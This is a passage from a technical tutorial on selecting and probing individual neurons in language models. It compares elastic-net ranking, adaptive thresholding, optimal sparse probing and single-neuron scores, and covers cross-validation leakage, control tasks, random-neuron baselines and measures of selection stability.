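Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, call this the grouping effect: strongly correlated predictors tend to enter or leave the model together. At an L1 penalty of 0.3, a $\lambda_2$ of 0.02 is enough to bring neuron 2 into the model. With $\lambda_2=0.5$, the regression selects neuron 1 alone only when the L1 penalty is between about 0.55 and 0.60.

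### Ranking neurons by elastic-net weights

Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net for this reason. They expected some properties to depend on a few focused neurons and others on groups of correlated ones, and they didn't want a method that kept only one neuron from each group. They called their method Linguistic Correlation Analysis. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) extended it to BERT and other transformers in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*. Their "neurons" are hidden-state dimensions, but the procedure would work the same way on feed-forward neurons. There are 9,984 of these dimensions, 768 from the embeddings and 768 from each of 12 layers.

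Their tasks have many labels, such as the parts of speech, so each neuron has a separate weight for each label. The procedure is:

1. Train a probe on all the neurons with both penalties. Durrani and colleagues try seven values for each penalty. They prefer pairs that give a large gap in accuracy between the top 20% and the bottom 20% of neurons while costing the full probe little accuracy.
2. For each label, sort the neurons by the absolute value of their weights. Take the fewest neurons that together hold some small percentage of that label's total absolute weight.
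3. Pool these neurons across labels, then raise the percentage step by step. The order in which neurons join the pool is their ranking.
4. Retrain a probe on the top 1% of neurons, then the top 2%, and so on, until its accuracy is within one percentage point of the full probe's.

As an example of step 3, suppose neurons A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for "noun", and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for "verb". A threshold of 50% of each label's weight selects A for "noun" and C for "verb". Raising the threshold to 80% adds B for "noun". Each label's most important neurons therefore rank near the top of the list, even if they matter for no other label.

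The neurons are selected by this ranking, not by which weights are zero. Durrani and colleagues train the probe by gradient descent, which tends to move weights back and forth across zero instead of setting them exactly to zero, and mild penalties suit the method. When Dalvi and colleagues tried a range of values on English parts of speech, the pair of penalties they chose reduced accuracy only from 94.0% to 93.4%. An L1 penalty a hundred times larger reduced it to 82.8%.

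In BERT, the top 5% of neurons gave 95.9% accuracy on parts of speech, compared with 96.2% for all of them. But Durrani and colleagues also retrained probes on a random 5%, which reached 94.1%, and on the lowest-ranked 5%, which reached 93.2%. When they instead kept the original probe and set all but 20% of the activations to zero, accuracy was 90.2% with the top neurons and 28.5% with random ones. The test without retraining mostly shows which neurons that particular probe uses. Retraining gives better evidence about which neurons contain the information, and it suggests that the information is spread across nearly the whole network.

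The grouping effect causes another problem with ranking by weight. If we add a neuron 3 that is uncorrelated with both neurons in the earlier pair and has a label correlation of 0.51, its weight under the same penalties is $(0.51-0.3)/1.5=0.14$. Neuron 3 then ranks above neuron 1, whose weight is 0.137, although neuron 1 is the better predictor. This happens because neuron 1 shares its weight with neuron 2. The problem is worse in larger groups. Each of ten identical neurons with a label correlation of 0.60 would have a weight of 0.029, and an unrelated neuron with a label correlation of only 0.35 would outrank all of them.

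Durrani and colleagues found that determiners such as "the" needed as few as 10 neurons, while nouns and verbs needed many more. This difference may well be real, but the counts also depend on $\lambda_2$, because a larger squared penalty spreads the weight over more neurons.

### Adaptive thresholding

A natural improvement is to drop a few neurons at a time and refit after each cut, which Gurnee and colleagues call adaptive thresholding. They train a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty on a large set of neurons, keep those with the largest absolute weights, retrain on them, and repeat on a fixed schedule. In their study of how sparsity changes with model size, the schedule ran from 256 neurons down to 1. A single pass gives a probe for every size on the schedule.

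In the three-neuron example, refitting changes which neuron ranks highest. The initial weights are 0.137, 0.100 and 0.14, so neuron 2 is removed first. Refitting without it raises neuron 1's weight to $0.30/1.5=0.20$, because the two neurons no longer share the weight. Neuron 3 stays at 0.14 and is removed next. This leaves neuron 1, the best single predictor, whereas ranking once by the initial weights would have placed neuron 3 highest.

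This depends on removing neurons gradually. A schedule that makes a large cut early could remove all ten of the identical neurons at once, since each has a small weight. Adaptive thresholding never restores a neuron it has dropped.

### Proving that a set is the best one

Gurnee and colleagues' other new method, optimal sparse probing, goes back to the original problem with a hard limit of $k$ neurons. It uses the algorithm of Bertsimas and colleagues, which solves

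$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i,\,w\cdot a_i+b)+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_jw_j^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert w\rVert_0\le k$$

Here $\ell$ can be the logistic loss or another convex loss. Gurnee and colleagues use the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y_i\cdot\text{score})$, which is zero for texts that the probe classifies correctly by a margin of at least 1. The squared penalty makes the search tractable.

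The algorithm avoids fitting every set by working out limits on how good the untried sets could be. Give each neuron a switch, 1 if it is in the set and 0 if it is out, and let $c$ be the lowest cost that a probe on that set can reach. Bertsimas and colleagues show how to extend $c$ to switches that are partly on, and prove that the resulting function is convex, like the inside of a bowl. A flat surface that touches a bowl at one point lies on or below it everywhere else. So after fitting a single set, we can calculate the tangent plane there and read off a lower bound on the cost of every other set. Each of these planes is a cutting plane. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

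1. Fit a probe on the current set. (The lasso supplies the starting set.)
2. Add the tangent plane at that set to the collection.
3. For each possible set, the highest plane gives the best available lower bound. Find the set for which this bound is lowest, using a general-purpose solver.
4. If that bound is as high as the lowest cost found so far, stop, since no other set can do better. If not, move to the new set and start again.

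We can do this by hand for the three neurons, with $k=1$, squared error and the same squared penalty as before ($1/\gamma=0.5$), but no L1 penalty. Fitting neuron 1 gives a weight of 0.4 and an objective value of 0.38. The correlations of neurons 1, 2 and 3 with the remaining error are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.51. For these settings, the slope of the plane in each direction is minus the square of the correlation. Swapping neuron 1 for neuron 2 leaves the bound unchanged ($+0.04-0.04=0$), and swapping it for neuron 3 lowers the bound by 0.22 ($+0.04-0.26=-0.22$).

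| Neuron in the set | Bound after fitting neuron 1 | Bound after fitting neuron 3 | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.082 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.380 | 0.106 | 0.388 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.413 | 0.413 |

After the first fit, the lower bound on neuron 3's objective value is 0.160, so the algorithm fits neuron 3 next and gets 0.413. The higher bound in each row now shows that no neuron can have an objective value below 0.380. This proves that neuron 1 is the best choice without fitting neuron 2.

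*Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (2017) proves that, for ordinary regression, this kind of procedure always reaches the exact solution after a finite number of planes. *Sparse Hierarchical Regression with Polynomials* (2017) notes that the worst case may need exponentially many, although a few are usually enough. In simulations by Bertsimas and colleagues, small datasets needed thousands of planes and large ones fewer than twenty. The algorithm usually found the best set early and spent most of its time proving that it was the best. Later work, including *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022), has made the search for the best subset faster.

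The solver's guarantee of optimality applies only to the neurons it is given. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues gave it only the 50 neurons in each layer with the largest difference in mean activation between the two classes. Fifty neurons form about 2 million sets of five, roughly a billionth of the sets of five in a full layer of one of their models, which has 3,072 neurons per layer. Neuron Q from the comedy example would not reach the solver, because its mean activation is the same for both labels.

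The solver also had a 60-second limit, which it often reached at larger values of $k$, and in those cases the selected set is not proven optimal. A proven optimum applies only to the hinge loss with a particular squared penalty, which often has to be fairly strong for the solver to finish quickly. The final probe is a logistic regression refitted on the chosen neurons, so the solver's optimal set may not be the best set for the probe.

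### Scoring one neuron at a time

The simplest methods skip the joint regression. They give each neuron a score for how well it separates the classes by itself, then take the $k$ highest. Common scores are:

- **Mean difference:** the absolute difference between the neuron's average activation on positive and negative examples. For standardised activations and balanced classes, it is twice the correlation with the label, so neuron 1 scores 1.2.
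- **Mutual information:** how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, whatever the shape of the relationship.
- **AUROC:** the measure used earlier for probes, with the neuron's activation as the score. Only the order of the activations matters, so rescaling a neuron has no effect. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because a negative weight reverses the order.

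The gated neuron described earlier has an activation of 5 or −5, equally often, on texts with the label, and 0 on the rest. Its mean difference is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, but its mutual information is as high as possible because the activation determines the label exactly. A linear probe can't use this neuron unless it is split, so a neuron with high mutual information may not improve the probe.

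All of these scores ignore overlap between neurons. If we want two of our three neurons, the mean difference picks neurons 1 and 2, which together explain 36.1% of the variance, while neurons 1 and 3 would explain 62%. But if we want a list of every neuron related to the label, these scores have an advantage over the lasso, because they give a high score to neuron 2, which is related to the label.

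Gurnee and colleagues compared several methods across their models and over 100 features. The results below are F1 scores on held-out data, from the best layer for each feature and model. They also tested the F-statistic, which compares variation between classes with variation within them. "L1 weights" means ranking neurons by their weights in an L1-penalised probe.

| Method | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | Seconds |
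|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The methods' scores are surprisingly close. For a single neuron, no method beats the mean difference. At eight neurons, the methods that consider neurons jointly are ahead by 1 to 2 points, as we'd expect if scoring neurons one at a time selects near-duplicates. L1 weights do worst of the non-random methods at $k=1$, which fits the problem with neuron 3, that the largest weight in a big probe doesn't always belong to the best single neuron. Optimal sparse probing leads from two neurons to five, then falls slightly behind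 L1 weights. A truly optimal method would do at least as well as the others on its own training objective, but this one can still do worse on held-out F1 because of the time limit, the choice of 50 neurons and the difference in loss.

The comparison leaves out AUROC and adaptive thresholding. Every method started from only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in the layer (50 for optimal sparse probing). This filter removes neurons like Q before the joint methods can use them, and it presumably makes the random neurons better than a random draw from the whole layer.

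Durrani and colleagues compared their ranking with Probeless, which ranks neurons by differences in mean activation, and found a larger gap with larger sets of neurons. In BERT, the two methods were close on parts of speech (95.9% and 95.5%). For chunking, which divides sentences into phrases and needed the top 10% of neurons, their method reached 95.0% and Probeless 90.4%. But they chose the size of each set by finding where their own ranking nearly matched the full probe, which favours their method.

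Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for covering a wide range of $k$, and optimal sparse probing when a guarantee of optimality is worth the computing time. They also suggest combining the methods, using a fast score to find promising neurons and layers and an exact method to refine the selection. The choice of $k$ needs separate evidence.

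None of this solves the problem of redundant neurons. The smallest good set leaves out neuron 2 because neuron 1 makes it unnecessary, and a better solver will leave it out more reliably. To find redundant neurons, Gurnee and colleagues suggest iterative pruning, which means selecting a set, removing it from the data, and selecting again. In the example, removing neuron 1 makes neuron 2 the best choice in the next round. The times in this table are from Gurnee and colleagues' comparison.

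| Method | What it optimises | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Gap between class averages, for each neuron alone | 0.3 seconds | Neurons that help only in combination. It finds redundant neurons but lets them fill the set |
| Mutual information | Any dependence between one neuron and the label | 32 seconds | Neurons that help only in combination. It can also pick neurons that a linear probe can't use |
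| AUROC | How well one neuron ranks the examples | One sort per neuron | Neurons that help only in combination, and those where both extremes go with the label |
| Lasso | Loss plus L1 penalty | 8 seconds to rank neurons by weight | Most members of a redundant group. A small change in the data can decide which one stays |
| Linguistic Correlation Analysis | Loss plus L1 and L2 penalties, followed by a ranking | A fit for each pair of penalties, then one for each set size | Redundant neurons, which rank too low because they share weight |
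| Adaptive thresholding | The same kind of loss, refitted as the set shrinks | One fit per set size | Neurons it dropped too early, and redundant neurons once the set is small |
| Optimal sparse probing | Loss plus L2 penalty, with at most $k$ neurons | 53 seconds, with a 60-second limit | Anything outside the 50 candidates, and redundant neurons that don't fit within $k$ |

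## Choosing the number of neurons and comparing them with controls

Every selection method needs a value of $k$, or a penalty that determines how many neurons remain. The usual way to choose is to measure accuracy on held-out texts for a range of sizes. Doubling $k$ each time covers the range in fewer steps, since the second neuron usually improves accuracy far more than the hundredth does. With the lasso we vary $\lambda$ instead, and the same $\lambda$ may keep different numbers of neurons in different folds.

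Suppose ten-fold cross-validation on the film reviews gives these results:

| Neurons | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy (%) | 76.0 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.6 |

The score is highest at 64 neurons, but 16 neurons do almost as well. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* describes a common rule of thumb, which is to choose the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. If the ten scores at 64 neurons have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the standard error is $1.9/\sqrt{10}=0.6$. The smallest size that reaches the resulting threshold of 90.4% is 16 neurons. For the lasso, the same rule means choosing the largest $\lambda$ within the tolerance.

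With a tolerance of two points, the answer would be 8 neurons. Because the number depends partly on the tolerance, a study should report both. The standard error is also only a rough guide, because the folds share much of their training data and so their scores aren't independent (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026, *Model validation in machine learning*).

### What the shape of the curve means

Performance sometimes stops improving after relatively few neurons. In *NeuroActiSep*, accuracy on TriviaQA rose quickly over the first few hundred neurons and peaked at 256 in two models and 512 in the third. Using 16 neurons gave a higher AUROC than a linear probe on the whole final-layer hidden state. For word pairs such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues plotted the probe's loss instead of its F1 score. The loss fell steadily as they added neurons, then abruptly stopped falling. They suggest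 that this kink might show how many neurons the model uses for the feature.

Other accuracy curves keep rising as neurons are added. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect false statements, small sets did badly, and accuracy improved until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the probe detected some general sign of an unexpected ending rather than a falsehood feature.

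Superposition is one of several possible causes of a curve that starts low and ends high. A model might also have a separate neuron for each sport, so that a probe for athletes needs all of them. Or the label might combine simpler properties. For example, a probe for living female soccer players might need one neuron for each of "living", "female" and "soccer". Gurnee and colleagues note that we can recognise the case of separate sport neurons by checking which neurons activate together, since each athlete should activate only one of them. This check doesn't distinguish superposition from a combination of properties.

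### Selecting again inside each fold

All of this assumes that the held-out texts are new to the whole procedure. Selecting the neurons once using all the texts, and then cross-validating only the final probe, can make pure noise look predictive.

Suppose 60 reviews are labelled at random, half of them positive, and we record 10,000 neurons whose activations are also random. No neuron has any real connection with the labels, but with so many neurons, some will match them by luck. The best will have an absolute correlation of about 0.48 with the labels, and the top twenty will all be above about 0.39. If we add up the activations of those twenty, flipping the sign of the negatively correlated ones, the sum gives the right label for about 59 of the 60 reviews. Cross-validating the final probe doesn't expose the problem, because the neurons were chosen using the labels of all the reviews, including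 the held-out ones.

Baygin and colleagues use the same set-up as a teaching example, and they fixed the counts in advance to illustrate the effect. Selecting before cross-validation gives 93.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% when selecting inside each fold.

Real studies have made this mistake. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes work by Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) on gene-expression data, with fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 genes. Cross-validation after gene selection gave error rates close to zero, but the error was 15–20% higher on samples not used in the selection. In one case, cross-validation still gave zero errors after they scrambled the labels.

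The correct procedure repeats everything in each fold:

1. Set aside the held-out texts.
2. Use only the remaining texts to scale the columns, filter the neurons, rank them and fit a probe at each size.
3. Score every probe on the held-out texts.
4. After the last fold, average the scores at each size and choose $k$.

Filtering belongs in step 2 even when it seems harmless. A filter that keeps the neurons with the largest mean differences uses the labels, so running it on all the texts causes the same problem. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (2019) shows that filters that ignore the labels, such as keeping the neurons that vary most, can also bias the estimated error when run on all the texts.

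Choosing $k$ this way uses the held-out scores, so the score at the chosen $k$ is slightly inflated. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) suggests nested cross-validation, which chooses $k$ in an inner loop and tests the result on an outer fold not used in that loop. With eight values of $k$, five inner folds and ten outer folds, this takes $10\times(5\times8+1)=410$ fits, which require little compute for small probes.

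Each fold may select different neurons, so the cross-validated score evaluates the selection procedure rather than any one set of neurons. To choose a single set, *NeuroActiSep* ranks neurons by how many folds selected them, then by their average score. It then trains and tests new probes on other datasets, whose labels did not influence the selection.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure is a good way to find leaks. Held-out accuracy should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, information about the held-out labels is probably reaching the selection or the probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences, keeping the order within each one, and repeats this ten times for each of three trained models. On a parity task where the baseline was 50%, the average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the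 probes trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97%.

But shuffling can't show whether a probe succeeds by memorising. If every occurrence of "run" gets its own random label, memorising the training examples doesn't help with new ones, so even a probe with a huge capacity to memorise scores at chance.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a test for this. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task gives each distinct word one random tag out of 45, and every occurrence of the word gets that tag. "Run" might always be an adverb, whether the sentence uses it as a noun or a verb. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, but a probe that recognises the word and remembers its tag will do well on new sentences. They then define

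$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model. The MLP probes below have one hidden layer.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
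| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The linear probe and the larger MLP are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP is far better at learning arbitrary ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than those on layer 2 but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that probes there use it as a shortcut.

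Gurnee and colleagues argue that a $k$-sparse probe can memorise little because it has few weights. But choosing the best ten of 3,072 neurons adds some flexibility, so a fair control should repeat the selection on the control labels.

The right control depends on what the probe might memorise. For film reviews, we could assign each film a random label and give that label to all of its reviews. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in a similar way. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed, which happens more often for states early in the chain. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Selectivity against the second control, measured with AUROC instead of accuracy, was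 positive for all 50 main probes and averaged 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so the probes used information beyond position.

Low selectivity doesn't always mean that the probe is at fault. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, although the paper's other experiments suggested that it had learned less of the task by itself than the alternatives. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the answers to a random task. In this control task, the random tag depends only on the word, which most representations do contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the representation, so it doesn't need selectivity to tune the probe.

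### Comparing with other neurons

Even a careful probe with no data leakage might do just as well on unselected neurons. To check, researchers fit the same kind of probe to another set of the same size. If the selected neurons do better, each control below rules out a different explanation.

| Control set | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random neurons from the whole model | Any $k$ neurons would do as well |
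| Layer-matched random neurons | The selected neurons do well only because of which layers they come from |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | The ranking has nothing to do with the label |
| Low-ranked neurons with high variance | The selected neurons win only because the low-ranked ones hardly vary |

Suppose ten selected neurons all come from layer 9 and give 89% accuracy. Ten random neurons from the whole model average 75%, but ten random neurons from layer 9 average 88%. Choosing the layer therefore accounts for 13 of the 14 points gained, and choosing neurons within it adds only one. Random sets vary, so both comparisons need more than one draw.

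In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi applied all four controls to hallucination in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method doesn't use a sparse regression. It scores neurons one at a time by the separation between class averages:

$$R_j=\big|\bar\delta_j^{\,\text{false}}-\bar\delta_j^{\,\text{true}}\big|\,\lVert v_j\rVert$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the activation minus the gate dot product, averaged over questions the model answered falsely or truthfully, and $v_j$ is the output vector. They keep the highest-scoring neurons and fit a logistic regression with only a squared (L2) penalty, known as ridge.

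Their first comparison used 8,000 examples built from the CounterFact dataset, and they selected neurons again in each of three folds. They kept as many neurons as the hidden state has coordinates, about 4,000, which is less than 1% of each model's neurons. The table shows AUROC.

| Input to the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons, mean of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
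| High variance, low score | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Final-layer hidden state | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

Random neurons did better on average than the selected ones in all three models, by two to five times the standard deviation across draws. Selection would look very successful if the lowest-ranked neurons were the only control. The high-variance control shows that low variance explains only a small part of the gap between the selected and lowest-ranked neurons.

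Redundancy is a likely reason why the ranking separates good neurons from bad ones but still does worse than a random draw. As with the mean difference, near-duplicates can fill the set, while 4,000 random neurons cover more of what the model computes. The selected neurons came mostly from the upper layers, and the paper suggests that many of them overlap. The linear probes' use of unstandardised columns may also have contributed, because it made the ridge penalty effectively weaker for neurons with large activations.

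Probes were also trained on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, using smaller sets of 4 to 256 neurons selected on CounterFact. At each size, the selected set was compared with 250 layer-matched random draws. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size in all three models, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, selection helped up to 64 neurons in Mistral, helped slightly up to 128 in Llama, and didn't help at any size in Qwen. The TruthfulQA results are noisier because the dataset has only about 800 usable questions per model.

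These experiments changed the datasets and the type of random control as well as the number of neurons, so we can't attribute the whole difference from the first comparison to neuron count. But the advantage also shrank within TriviaQA as the number of neurons grew, and Vankadaru and colleagues found the same trend in medical models. For the features that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the best method's F1 lead over random neurons fell from 0.26 with one neuron to 0.15 with eight. Beating random neurons at $k=8$ is therefore good evidence that selection found unusually informative neurons, but it doesn't mean that the rest of the network lacks the information.

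### A good probe can hide a poor ranking

Accuracy depends on both the neurons and the probe that reads them. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) points out that studies often use the same probe to rank neurons and to evaluate the ranking. A poor ranking could then score well because the probe is strong.

They separated the two by pairing each ranking with different probes. Their "neurons" are the 768 hidden-state dimensions of two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R. They used nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes (such as gender and tense) and three layers, which gave 156 combinations per model. They compared three ways to rank neurons:

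- **Linear** ranks by the weights of a linear probe, in a slightly modified version of Linguistic Correlation Analysis.
- **Gaussian** assumes that activations follow a normal distribution, and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves a classifier built on that assumption.
- **Probeless**, which they introduced, is the ranking by mean differences described earlier.

They also reversed each ranking, so that the worst neurons came first, and added a random order. They tested all seven orders with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier.

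In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as we'd hope. In the others, the choice of classifier could outweigh the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear classifier with its own top neurons. In other cases, the Gaussian classifier did so badly that the linear one beat it even when using a reversed ranking. The Gaussian classifier also had lower selectivity once the sets of neurons were large enough, which suggests that it succeeded partly by memorising words.

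Holding the classifier fixed gives a fairer test of the rankings. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but its own ranking was better for larger sets.

### Information the model may not use

Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model uses the neurons that a ranking puts first. To change a word's gender or tense, they moved each of the top neurons from its average for the old value towards its average for the new one:

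$$h_j\leftarrow h_j+\alpha_j\left(\bar h_j^{\,\text{new}}-\bar h_j^{\,\text{old}}\right)$$

The step size $\alpha_j$ ran from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron down to 0 for the lowest. The rest of the model then predicted the word. Changing "makes" to "made" counts as a success for tense, but changing it to "prepared" doesn't, because that changes more than the tense. The table gives the success rate in M-BERT at the point where moving more neurons stopped improving it, with the number of neurons in brackets.

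| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

Probeless usually did worse than the other rankings in the probing tests, but here it had the highest success rate in most cases and often needed fewer neurons. The Gaussian ranking was the best for small probes but generally the worst here. So the neurons that are best for a probe are not necessarily the ones that most affect the model's predictions. In XLM-R, Linear and Probeless were about equally good, and Gaussian was again worse.

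The test somewhat favours Probeless. It moves neurons by the difference between class averages, and Probeless picks the neurons for which that difference is largest, so the test moves its neurons further. Probeless also caused more errors unrelated to the attribute. The type of intervention matters too. Moving 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 caused errors on 49% of words, while setting the same 50 to zero caused errors on 1%.

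Gurnee and colleagues reply that optimal sparse probing avoids confusing a good probe with a good ranking. If a solver proves that no other set of $k$ neurons gives a lower loss, the quality of a ranking no longer matters. As described earlier, this guarantee is limited by the solver's running time and its short list of candidates. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the set. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that probing gives "limited insight into causation". When they switched off individual neurons that predicted people's gender or occupation, the model's answers to questions about those facts barely changed.

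## Checking whether the same neurons are selected again

Suppose a lasso selects 60 of a model's 9,216 units, and a probe on those 60 does well on held-out texts. Repeating the procedure on new, similar texts might select the same 60 units, or a mostly different set that predicts just as well. We can't tell which will happen from held-out accuracy, so we have to repeat the selection and compare the sets.

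### What to change between runs

The usual test is to draw several bootstrap samples of the texts and run the selection on each, as Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) describe in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*. A bootstrap sample has as many texts as the original dataset but is drawn with replacement, so it repeats some texts and leaves out about 37% of them.

The selected sets may differ a lot for three main reasons, according to Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020) in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*. There may be too few texts, so that some neurons help only by luck. Some neurons may be nearly identical, like the correlated pair in the earlier example. Or quite different groups of neurons may contain the same information. Adding more texts fixes the first problem but not the second.

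The test is easier to pass when the samples share many texts. Two training sets from the same five-fold cross-validation share 75% of their texts, while two independently drawn random halves of a dataset share about 50%. If the dataset contains groups of related texts, such as thirty reviews of one film, we should resample whole groups.

Changing the random seed is a different test from resampling the data. With the same table and the same penalty, the lasso has a single solution unless there are exact ties, so a new seed should change nothing. If it does, the solver probably stopped too early. But the seed often controls something else, such as which answers a language model samples. In Blicharz and Grunwald's work, the three seeds change how the texts are divided into folds, so changing the seed there is another way of resampling the data.

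Seeds can matter more for other methods. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched protein language models for circuits (sets of components that together perform a task) and repeated the search with five seeds. In one model, 9,461 neurons appeared in at least one circuit, but only 3,394 appeared in four or more. In another, the figures were 19,233 and 3,510. The search kept a fixed percentage of neurons in each layer, which the paper gives as one likely cause of the variation. To meet such a quota, the search has to include some neurons that barely qualify.

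Changing the penalty should change how many neurons are selected, so the useful check is whether the larger set contains the smaller one. If a neuron is selected under a strong penalty but not under a weaker one, its selection depended on which other neurons the strong penalty excluded.

Finally, we can change the selection method. The lasso selects neurons that predict well together, while the mean difference scores each neuron separately. The two methods may select different neurons even with unlimited data, because they define "salient" differently.

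### Overlap and chance

The most common measure of agreement between two sets $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard overlap:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two sets of 60 neurons share 45, they together contain $60+60-45=75$ different neurons, so the overlap is $45/75=0.60$. With more than two runs, we average the overlap over all pairs of runs, so fifteen runs give 105 pairs to average.

If both sets were random draws from 9,216 units, each member of $A$ would have a probability of $60/9{,}216$ of being in $B$, so the sets would share $60\times60/9{,}216=0.39$ units on average. The Jaccard overlap expected by chance is therefore about $0.39/119.6=0.003$.

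An overlap of 0.60 is therefore more than 180 times the chance level, but beating chance is a weak standard. Blicharz and Grunwald compared the sets they selected for six text generators and found an average overlap about 24 times the chance level. The average Jaccard was 0.073, or about 8 shared neurons between two sets of 60. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* counts a single neuron shared between sets of 10 and 4 as significant overlap, with a p-value of 0.0001, because the model has 348,160 neurons to choose from. Neurons that no method would ever select lower the chance level, which makes any given overlap look more impressive.

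The comparison with chance also assumes that neurons are selected at random from the whole model. If a procedure ignores the labels and picks 60 neurons at random from the 240 that vary most, two runs share 15 neurons on average. That gives a Jaccard of 0.14, over 40 times the chance level. A better baseline repeats the selection with the labels shuffled anew for each run. Any remaining overlap comes from the procedure's tendency to select certain neurons regardless of the labels.

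Some measures correct for chance. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes Kuncheva's index as one of the two most widely accepted measures, along with Jaccard. For two sets of $k$ neurons out of $p$ that share $o$, it is

$$\frac{o-k^2/p}{k-k^2/p}$$

The corrected score equals 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. Our two sets score 0.748, almost the same as the uncorrected share of 45/60 (0.75), so the correction makes little difference for small sets. It matters for large sets, because two random sets that each contain half of a model's neurons have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33.

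Kuncheva's index needs sets of equal size, which the lasso doesn't guarantee. Nogueira and colleagues list five properties a good measure should have. It should handle sets of any size, rise as the selection varies less, stay within fixed limits, reach its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and have the same expected value for random selections of any size. None of the 15 existing measures they examined had all five properties, so they proposed a new one that has them.

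Jaccard similarity also drops when two sets differ in size, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. If a strong penalty selects 30 neurons and a weaker one selects the same 30 plus 30 more, the score is only 0.5. It helps to also report the share of the smaller set that appears in the larger one. Empty sets inflate the score instead. When Blicharz and Grunwald tried different penalties and sample sizes, some of the strictest settings selected no neurons and got a perfect score of 1.

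### How often each neuron gets in

An average overlap doesn't tell us which neurons are reliable. Imagine two procedures that both select 60 neurons per run:

- Procedure A always selects the same 45 neurons and fills the other 15 places with new ones every time.
- Procedure B picks 60 neurons at random from a fixed pool of 80.

Two runs of procedure A share 45 neurons on average, as do two runs of procedure B, so both have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.60. But A selects the same 45 neurons in every run, while B selects each neuron in its pool in only 75% of runs.

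The fraction of runs that select a neuron is its selection frequency. Nogueira and colleagues prove how these frequencies relate to overlap. If $\hat p_j$ is the selection frequency of neuron $j$ over $M$ runs, and $\bar k$ is the average size of the sets, then

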